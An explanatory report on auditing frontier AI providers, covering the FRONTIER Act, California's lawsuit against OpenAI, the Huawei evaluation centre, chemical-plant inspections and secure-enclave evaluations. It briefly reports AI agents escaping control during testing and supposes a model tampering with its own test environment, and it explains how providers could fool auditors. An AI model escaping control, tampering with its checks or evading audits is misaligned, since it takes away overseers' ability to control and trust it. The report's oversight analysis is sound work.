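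The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large provider to have an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large provider, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an "independent verification organization". This verifier would continuously assess whether the provider's framework and safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months. The Commerce Department would license verifiers and check their independence from the AI industry.

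The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, if it valued the benefits at $5 billion. The bill doesn't specify whether benefits to the provider's shareholders should count as much as losses to everyone else. How this test worked in practice would depend largely on the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department set for assessments.

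The bill's access rules are stronger than those in Illinois's SB 315, which mentions only "materials". A verifier could demand timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The provider's precautions would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. That list omits cybersecurity, although the bill's rules for ordinary compliance audits include it. A provider could probably still insist on a secure reading room, since network plans and model weights are also confidential business information.

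If a provider refused to share its network diagrams, for example, the verifier would have to describe any material limit on access in its report. The report would go to the Commerce Department and the provider at the same time, so the provider couldn't edit the department's copy. Each day of refusal would be a separate violation, and the maximum penalty would reach $30 million after 30 days. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order the provider to open its files. If officials thought the public version was too heavily redacted, they could ask the department to compare it with the original.

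Verifiers would have a reason to report problems, because the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is where the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but been ignored. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Small evaluators could hardly take on the work without some protection, because one claim could bankrupt them. But with so little legal exposure, their main incentive to be careful would have to be the threat of losing their licence.

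The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified. Representative Ted Lieu's rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

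### The dispute over state laws

Most of the published opposition to the bill concerns its effect on the states, which it would stop from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), those three laws are already a de facto national standard because the leading providers operate in all three states.

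If the federal bill became law in December 2026, its compliance audits would be due by December 2027, just before those in Illinois begin. Providers would also have until December 2027 to publish a federal framework, but the ban on state rules has no such delay. California could therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty a year before the federal duty began, unless a court read "new" as exempting laws already in force. The largest providers would get a further year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client, so their first assessments might not start until 2028.

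At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the June draft, but the bill as introduced has no end date.

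Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would replace only weaker state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits where they were stricter than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal law that barred stricter state rules, and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

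The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In November, Jay Obernolte, the Republican lead sponsor, said he hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, as Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported. He may have meant the Great American AI Act, since the newspaper describes funding for a federal AI standards centre, and the FRONTIER Act contains no such funding. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so a new version would probably look more like Trahan's outline.

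### Compelling evidence through a lawsuit

California has no audit law like Illinois's, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, is seeking OpenAI's records through a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. He opened an investigation in September 2026 and served the subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) also announced a subpoena to OpenAI, on 24 August.

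California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to share information. No court has ruled on either account.

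Bonta sued on 16 November under two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. He must prove that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public, but not that the attack on Hugging Face was a reportable incident under SB 53. He can use the lawsuit to obtain evidence.

In a California civil case, each side can demand documents, inspect computer systems and question witnesses under oath. If OpenAI withheld its incident records, Bonta could ask the judge to order the company to hand them over. If OpenAI defied the order, the judge could fine it and treat disputed facts as proven against it. OpenAI can veto Apollo Research's choice of interviewees, but it would have to ask the judge to excuse a witness Bonta chose.

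OpenAI can ask for a protective order to protect its secrets. Judges often allow only named lawyers and outside experts to read source code, sometimes on a computer with no network connection, and forbid them to use what they learn outside the case. These precautions resemble those in SB 315. California also recognises a privilege for trade secrets, but it doesn't apply where secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The main advantage of a lawsuit is that a judge can read the disputed material in private and decide whether the objection is justified.

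A lawsuit is a poor substitute for regular audits, however. It usually starts after the harm has occurred, and the exchange of evidence can take years. That exchange covers only what is relevant to the claims, so Bonta couldn't use it to inspect how OpenAI protects every model it owns. Documents under a protective order may never become public, especially if the parties settle. In the Illinois example, a judge's order for the network diagrams might arrive long after the provider had rebuilt the network.

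The suit could still lead to ongoing checks on OpenAI. Bonta wants the court to make the company test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, and a judge or a settlement could require an outside monitor to check that it does. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't block the suit, because it exempts general laws that don't single out AI developers. But it would forbid states to enforce any "order" that imposes new audit duties on those developers, so OpenAI might argue that a state court could no longer appoint a monitor.

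## Earlier inspections under secrecy: Huawei's code and chemical plants

Governments inspected secret technology long before frontier models existed. From 2010, British engineers examined the source code of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and until 2023 American officials reviewed the security plans of chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, gives international inspectors the right to enter sites that a state would prefer to keep closed. Each arrangement had to protect the inspected party's secrets, but in the American case an intruder broke into the system that held the inspectors' files.

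### A centre that Huawei paid for

Huawei sells equipment for telephone and internet networks, and British operators bought a great deal of it. Huawei and the British government set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security flaws in the equipment. Huawei owns and funds the centre. The government vets the staff, leads the appointment of senior managers and has the final say on which products the centre examines, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*.

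The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020. Staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits work under escort until they receive it, which usually takes six months. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that one recruit failed the vetting and had to leave.

The board has supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chairs the board, and a senior Huawei executive is deputy chair. Members try to agree, but GCHQ decides if they can't. Every year the board commissions the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters isn't interfering with the centre, and the government pays for the audit.

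Huawei could still slow the work down. In 2020 it missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested, and auditors had reported similar delays before. It was also late renewing the letter that lets the centre's director manage money and staff without asking headquarters. The board found that neither lapse had harmed the work, and was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products.

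Even so, paying for the centre didn't guarantee Huawei a favourable verdict. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The board lowered this to "limited assurance" in 2018 and kept it there in 2019 and 2020. Anthropic also pays its evaluator Faculty directly, but no government agency supervises that arrangement.

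### What the engineers found

The engineers do their core work in a building that British security teams judged secure enough for sensitive work and Huawei's own teams accredited to hold all of the company's source code. In 2018, the centre completed 39 evaluations of single products and three evaluations of operators' networks that combined several products. The NCSC wanted an evaluation of every relevant product at least every two years.

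The centre's staff worked only on its premises, so the 2020 lockdowns limited how many could work at once. American sanctions on Huawei also hampered the centre, and the number of evaluations fell from 42 to 29 that year. The sanctions applied to the centre because it was a Huawei business unit, and an auditor that belongs to the company it inspects can be affected by that company's legal problems in the same way. Huawei and the NCSC therefore agreed to move the centre into a new company.

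The board's report on 2020 mentions no leak of Huawei's code. That is weak evidence that the code was safe, because Ernst & Young's audit didn't cover who could enter the building or log in to its computers.

"Limited assurance" was a judgement on Huawei's products. The board continued to praise the centre's staff, who had found poor code, badly managed third-party software and an old operating system that its supplier would soon stop supporting. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) pointed out that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, considered the security flaws typical of the industry. He may be right, but there was no direct comparison because Britain had no similar centre for Huawei's competitors.

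The inspections did lead to repairs. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had dealt with about half of the circuit boards that ran the old operating system, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year. But the oversight board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality, so the centre kept finding new flaws.

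### Matching the code to the equipment

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. People can read source code far more easily than a binary, but reading it is useful only if the equipment's binary came from that code. The check works as follows:

1. Huawei gives the centre the source code and the tools to build it.
2. The centre compiles its own binary.
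3. It compares the result with the binary installed in a British network.
4. Huawei explains any difference.

The comparison is difficult because a different compiler version, or a date stamp that the compiler inserts, can change the binary even if the source code is the same. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove deception, but a malicious change could go unnoticed among harmless ones. To rule that out, the vendor needs a repeatable build, a process that produces the same binary from the same source code every time.

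The NCSC wanted repeatable builds for all Huawei products in British networks, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. By 2018, Huawei and the centre had achieved this for only one of the four products they had worked on. A year later, Fortune (2019) reported that Huawei still couldn't prove that the code it submitted was the code in its equipment. During 2020, ten years after the centre opened, eight product builds met the NCSC's standard. Huawei promised that, from that December, every official release of its network products sold in Britain would also meet it.

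An auditor of a frontier model has the same problem, because the provider could submit one version for testing and give customers another. The check is easier in one respect, because weights need no compiling. The auditor can compute a short digital fingerprint of the submitted file and compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. But a model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, filters and the software that runs it, so the auditor has to check those too.

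In another respect, the check is much harder for closed AI models. British operators kept Huawei's equipment in their own networks, so the centre could compare its own binary with one that a customer held. Customers of a closed model see only its answers. The provider therefore supplies both the model for the audit and the evidence of which model it runs for customers, unless the auditor can inspect the servers or use cryptography to link the audited model to the one in use.

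A two-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. Anthropic already had Mythos 5.1 when ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Auditors could check the process for deploying each new version, with automatic comparisons at every release. A leak would be more serious than in Huawei's case, because a thief with Huawei's code would still have to build the equipment, while stolen weights are ready to run on rented chips.

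### Security plans for chemical plants

The US programme, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, was meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or sabotaging the plants that held them. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a plant, as Mitch and colleagues note in their study for RAND. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the programme. A plant went through four steps:

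1. A plant with more than a set quantity of a listed chemical filled in a "Top-Screen" survey, which covered the amount, concentration and storage of each chemical.
2. If CISA classed the plant as high-risk, the plant submitted a vulnerability assessment that identified its critical assets and weak points.
3. It also submitted a security plan that explained how it would meet up to 18 standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access.
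4. CISA reviewed the plan and sent inspectors to compare it with the site. After approving it, CISA sent inspectors back to check that the plant was following it.

The standards set out what a plant had to achieve but not how. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that stores chemicals in one building, where good locks may work better than a fence around the campus. Flexible standards depend on inspectors who can judge whether an unusual plan is good enough. They also go out of date if nobody maintains them, and by 2020 the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for plants in more than a decade.

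A legal category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, protected the documents. People had to complete training before they could see the material, and Vumetric's *CISA says crooks used Ivanti bugs to snoop around high-risk chemical facilities* (2024) reported that the same applied to plant staff who used CISA's online portal. These rules reduced the risk from careless or curious readers but would not stop an intruder who got in through a software flaw.

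### The January 2024 intrusion

CISA kept the documents in the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the system behind that portal. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, someone broke in through a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access device. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a hidden program that could run commands and used it several times over two days. On 19 January, CISA had ordered federal agencies to secure their Ivanti devices.

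The intruder may have had access to:

- the Top-Screen surveys, with the plants' addresses and chemical stocks;
- the vulnerability assessments;
- the security plans, including types of locks, alarms and cybersecurity controls;
- personal details of people whom the government had checked for links to terrorism;
- user accounts.

CISA said it found no evidence that anyone had stolen data or gone beyond the Ivanti device. It also said it had encrypted all the information and that the intruder's type of access did not reveal the keys.

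The department had been less reassuring in an April notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025), a US senator, later attached to a letter to CISA. The department wrote that the system was so antiquated, and CISA could see so little of what happened inside it, that the agency "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment, though the department believed the system's design had hidden them.

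The department rated the risk of harm to the 506,191 people in the vetting records as moderate. That rating didn't cover the chance that someone would use a security plan to attack a plant. The notice also suggested that much of the other information might already be public. That may be true of a plant's address, but the law restricted access to the vulnerability assessments because they were not public.

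The intruder may not have been targeting chemical plants. The same flaw affected many organisations that used Ivanti's products, and attackers got into a second CISA system at about the same time. The department had not identified the intruder by April 2024, though the methods matched those of state-sponsored hackers. The case still shows that a regulator can expose the security plans it collects and then be unable to tell whether anyone took them.

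CISA could have avoided much of this exposure. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* noted that Congress had let the programme expire in July 2023, so CISA could no longer enforce the plans when the intruder got in six months later. Record-keeping rules may have obliged CISA to keep some of the documents, but they are unlikely to have required keeping them on a system accessible from the internet.

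The same danger arises when an AI regulator collects security documents from every provider. The European Commission has already asked roughly ten companies how they prevent the theft of their models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each company has a 1% chance per year of losing its security plan to an intruder, and that the Commission has a 1% chance of losing its copies of all ten. The expected number of exposed plans then doubles, from 0.1 a year to about 0.2, and there is a new 1% chance of losing them all at once. If officials read the plans at the companies' offices and kept only their conclusions, they would avoid most of this added risk.

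An AI provider's networks change much faster than a chemical plant's fences and storage tanks, which stay in place for years. A stolen description of the networks therefore goes out of date sooner than a stolen plan of the plant, but so does an inspector's approval. A foreign intelligence service may also be able to steal model weights without leaving its own offices, whereas an attacker has to travel to a chemical plant.

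### Managed access to suspected weapons sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the conflict between inspection and secrecy most directly. A member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other state's territory. The site might be a military base or an innocent factory with valuable trade secrets, so the Convention's Verification Annex provides for "managed access", under which the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors may see.

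The state may take protective measures, several of which would suit an AI provider.

| Measure in the Convention | Possible equivalent at an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and log off computers | Close files on unrelated projects |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Let the auditor test a model without seeing its architecture |
| Limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products of their breakdown, are present | Run an agreed program on the weights that returns only "yes" or "no" |
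| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter | Let the auditor choose which logs or training runs to open |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site | Let one vetted auditor read the most sensitive documents |

Limiting the answers to "yes" or "no" protects weights very well against copying. Each answer carries at most one bit, so 10,000 answers carry at most 1.25 kilobytes. The largest version of Meta's leaked LLaMA model filled about 130 gigabytes, roughly 100 million times as much. A few bits can still reveal a trade secret, such as whether a model uses a particular design, so the provider and the auditor would have to agree on the questions in advance.

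Choosing which buildings to inspect works like sampling access logs. If one of 20 buildings contains a hidden weapons workshop and inspectors may enter any five, they have a 25% chance of finding it. The state doesn't know which five they will pick, so it can't prepare only those for the visit.

If the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer inspectors another way to settle their concern. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway. It may not use its right to protect secrets to hide a breach of the treaty. In their final report, the inspectors assess how much access and cooperation they received, and the treaty organisation's Executive Council, made up of member states, considers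 whether a violation occurred.

A duty like the Convention's would help with the dispute over model architecture. Anthropic could still withhold its architecture from METR, but it would have to offer other evidence that the design doesn't hide the model's reasoning.

There are good reasons to be cautious about using chemical inspections as a model for AI. The procedure has been rehearsed, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Chemists can check a sample against an agreed list, but there is no comparable list of dangerous features to look for in a model's weights. If a program reports that a model has no such features, that result is only as reliable as the program's test.

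Digital evidence is also easier to remove. The inspected state can keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, but they can watch the exits while they wait. They could see a lorry taking chemicals away, but not an employee inside deleting a log or moving a model to another server. A provider would therefore have to preserve its records from the moment it received notice, preferably in a form that reveals later changes.

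### RAND's lessons for AI

Mitch and colleagues studied what made American security rules work, and their best evidence concerns independent checks. For years, the Department of Defense let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked protections as basic as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The department now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Health regulators also found widespread violations of data security rules when they began auditing hospitals and insurers that had previously assessed themselves.

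Independent checks can be unreliable. In the payment card industry, companies can show part of their compliance with automated scans, but researchers found that some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates. Regulators can also lack staff. The number of American health data investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while reported incidents and complaints rose substantially.

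The researchers argue that the choice of system for AI should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe the technology to be. Their strictest option would create a regulator within the US Commerce Department, with its toughest rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Providers of such models would have to plan for thieves backed by foreign governments, admit inspectors and report serious security incidents within 72 hours. Government hackers from CISA or the National Security Agency could test their defences. A provider might get 30 days to repair a critical failure, and fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million, with more for each day of delay.

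Under this option, providers would also send the regulator vulnerability assessments, security plans and network scan results. These are much the same kinds of documents that CISA stored in its chemical security system, so the regulator would need a safer way to handle them.

Staffing may be the greater obstacle. Mitch and colleagues see the small number of frontier providers as an advantage because a regulator could get to know each one well. But the Banbury centre needed about 40 vetted specialists for one company, and its board warned that few people had the skills and could also pass the vetting. At that rate, ten AI providers would need about 400 people. The experts behind the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice asked for 100. Many people with the right skills already work for the providers.

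## Checking a model without handing it over

An auditor can test a model thoroughly without holding a copy of it. The simplest way is to work in a guarded room at the provider's offices. The provider can also give access over a connection too slow to extract the weights, run the test in a trusted execution environment, or publish a cryptographic proof of the result. A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, is a protected area of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator. These methods differ mainly in what the auditor must still accept without checking.

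### A secure room

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that AI auditors work in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), the kind of closed room that intelligence agencies use for secret documents. They cite the LLaMA leak and the January 2024 leak of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French provider Mistral. Mistral had shared the weights with business partners that were building products, and an employee of one of them reportedly leaked the model. Neither leak came from an audit, but an auditor with a copy of a model could leak it in the same way.

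An audit in a secure room would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider puts a terminal in a room shielded against sound and radio signals, and connects it to the model.
2. Guards take the auditor's phone and other belongings at the door.
3. The auditor runs any test, including white-box ones.
4. The auditor leaves without paper or drives, and the two sides follow an agreed procedure for releasing the findings.

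The auditor can see everything in the room but can take away only what they can memorize. At one number per second, reading out a trillion weights would take more than 31,000 years. But a clever training method may fit in one sentence, so the room protects weights much better than trade secrets.

Volkov and colleagues also describe a less strict version, in which the auditor uses a laptop that has no USB ports or printer and can only connect to the provider's systems. The provider can watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. This is more convenient, but outside a guarded room nothing stops the auditor from photographing the screen.

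Working in a secure room could make auditors less productive, though Volkov and colleagues leave open whether it would cut their productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. With a tenfold cut, a 20-day evaluation would yield two days' worth of work. Putting the rooms in universities or cities with many AI companies would reduce travel, and auditors of several providers could share them.

A secure room protects the provider from the auditor but does little to stop the provider from undermining the audit. The provider chooses which model to connect to the terminal, and it might not be the one that customers use. The provider can also record the test questions.

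### Remote access to the model's internals

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also rank working on site first, but they considered it impractical without an international inspection body because governments may regard foreign inspectors as spies. That is a good reason to doubt that a Chinese provider would admit European officials, but a weaker objection to private auditors such as METR, whose staff now work in Anthropic's offices.

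As an interim measure, they propose remote access that lets an auditor run almost any test without copying the weights:

1. The auditor logs in with an account limited to the tasks in the contract.
2. The auditor sends test code, and the provider's servers run it on the model.
3. The results return through an isolated network with a cap on how much data can leave.
4. A log that nobody can alter records each action.
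5. The auditor checks a digital fingerprint of the weights, to make sure that nobody has swapped the model during the evaluation.

The last step is unreliable if the provider's own server calculates the fingerprint, because a dishonest provider can report the right one while running a different model. Remote access also brings back the risk of stolen and shared logins. In one scenario that Tlaie and Farrell list, someone accidentally posts an access key in public, which requires neither a skilled attacker nor a dishonest auditor.

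### Limiting what leaves the server

A cap on outgoing data works because weights are enormous. The time needed to copy them is

days = size of the weights / data allowed out per day

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. The table shows what two possible caps would allow, assuming six bytes per English word and 10,000 activations per layer for each token, at two bytes per activation.

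| Daily cap | Time to copy the weights | Text that can leave in a day | Activations from one layer that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 1 million days (about 2,700 years) | About 170,000 words | 50 tokens' worth |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days (about 2.7 years) | About 170 million words | 50,000 tokens' worth |

The lower cap makes it hopeless to steal the weights through this connection. The higher cap leaves less margin, since a thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte each would need 500 days, or 50 days with ten separately capped accounts. The cap should therefore apply to the auditors' combined traffic. The cap also requires separate servers for the audit, because a popular model sends its customers far more than a gigabyte of text a day.

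Auditors can work within a low export cap if they analyse the data on the provider's side. Suppose a lie detector needs one layer's activations for a single token from each of 3,000 transcripts, the largest number Goyal and colleagues used. Those activations total 60 megabytes, which would take 60 days to export at the lower cap and under an hour and a half at the higher one. If the detector runs next to the model, only its verdicts need to be exported.

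A cap does not stop someone from imitating the model, because the imitator needs its answers rather than its weights. In 20 working days at one megabyte a day, an auditor could collect about 3.3 million words, or 10,000 answers of 330 words each. A competitor could use them to train a smaller model in the original's style and with some of its skills. The copy would probably be worse, but collecting the answers would take less than a month, while extracting the weights would take 2,700 years. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent most audits, because auditors need answers too.

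Besides the query reviews and contract clauses that the RUSI taskforce recommends, providers can keep the model's answers on the server and release only the scores. If each score is one byte, 10,000 of them release only ten kilobytes of data. The auditor then has to trust the machine that does the scoring, and enclaves are an attempt to justify that trust.

### How an enclave works

The chip maker gives each chip a secret number, which the chip uses to derive a key for signing messages. The maker also publishes a certificate so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the machine's operator cannot read. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it to produce the hardware attestation.

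A "double-blind" test hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the provider. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that amounts to this:

1. The provider or the auditor rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. Whoever does this can switch it off but gets no other privilege.
2. Both sides request a hardware attestation and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use.
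3. The provider uploads its weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor uploads the questions and the scoring code, all encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen.
6. The enclave shuts down and its contents disappear.

Reviewing the code could reveal any secrets it contains. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The approved operations are all basic, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none can send data out.

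If all this works, the hardware attestation shows that a particular program ran in a genuine enclave. Adding fingerprints of the weights and questions also shows which ones the program used. The auditor can then verify the test without relying on the provider's account of it, and the provider doesn't have to hand over the model.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old and openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of waiting for the computers. The participants, who were already on the same call,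 spent the rest of the time writing and approving the test. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation this way, but neither put a real secret at risk.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that publishes its results in a public log. They tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip outside an enclave. Their price table lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

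Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have since removed most of that overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters on Nvidia's B200 chips with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. The loss was 30–40% when the software was badly configured, and 10–13% for training on eight chips. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. They measured speed and did not test whether the enclave kept data secret.

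Size is no longer the obstacle it was in March 2025, when Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a machine with eight of them has 1,464. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fit on that machine, with some memory left to run it. Larger models, or a trillion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight, would need more than one machine. Asad and Grunseid did not measure performance across multiple machines, and Trask and colleagues leave it to future work.

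On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which fitted on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. But this time the evaluation involved real secrets. AVERI, the evaluation institute where Miles Brundage works, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test of harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

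The evaluators sent prompts and read the answers, so they had black-box access with much better secrecy. An enclave could also run code that reads activations, but this test didn't include that. The technical paper gives no scores, so it provides no evidence of how safe the model is.

NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. Such standards could help shorten the approval process, which was long in the 2024 pilot. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than computing does.

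### Who controls the hardware attestation

A hardware attestation is only as trustworthy as the companies behind it. In the Gemini test, Google filled several of the important roles, which weakens the usual argument for enclaves, that the chip maker and the cloud operator would have to conspire to cheat the user.

| Party | What it controls | What it could do if dishonest | In the Gemini test |
|---|---|---|---|
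| Chip maker | Signing keys, certificates and closed low-level software | Certify a fake enclave, or build in a way to read a real one | Intel and Nvidia |
| Cloud operator | The machine, the building and sometimes the service that checks signatures | Attack the hardware, or approve a false attestation if nobody else checks it | Google |
| Provider | The weights and the code that runs them | Supply a different model, or hide code that leaks the questions | Google |
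| Auditor | The questions and the scoring code | Design a test whose results reveal secrets about the model | AVERI or the Singapore institute |

Google's service signed and verified the attestation report, so others had to trust Google more, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Rewriting Gemini to use only open components would have taken too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its published source, because the build needs Google's private signing keys. The centre in Banbury had the same difficulty with Huawei's binaries.

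None of this suggests that Google cheated. It was trying out a method and had little reason to risk its reputation over a small model. A regulator investigating a provider it suspects of lying would need a stricter arrangement. It could rent the machine from a cloud company that doesn't compete in AI, check the chip makers' signatures with its own software, and insist on code that outsiders can rebuild. Then even one honest person who rebuilds the code and gets a different fingerprint could expose a substitution.

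It is harder to avoid trusting chip makers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which to believe. This makes results harder to forge, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one enclave. If each of three enclaves had an independent 1% chance of being broken (an invented figure), a forger who had to break all three would succeed one time in a million, while a thief would succeed almost 3% of the time.

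Researchers have shown that attackers with physical access to a machine can defeat current enclaves. Intel and AMD have generally replied that their products aren't designed to withstand such attacks, although AMD issued a firmware update against one of them. That position is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers and other tenants, but it is much less reassuring in an audit, where the company with physical access may be the one under investigation. Enclaves therefore work best in a building the provider doesn't control, or in a locked room that neither side can enter alone.

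Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models for dangerous cyber skills, because a model that altered its own test environment would change the fingerprint, which would halt the machine. However, the fingerprints they describe cover software as it loads. They also warn that an administrator who can log in to a badly configured enclave could change the code after the chip has signed it. A capable model might do the same. An evaluator would need continuous checks as well as the isolation that was missing from Irregular's tests.

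### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge proof removes the chip maker from the list of parties to trust. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string of data calculated from the weights and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the provider can't later claim that it came from different ones. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use commitments in an audit that works like this:

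1. The provider publishes a commitment C to its weights w, made with a random number r.
2. The auditor chooses a test F.
3. The provider runs the test on its own machines and publishes the score s, together with a proof.
4. Anyone can check the proof, even years later.

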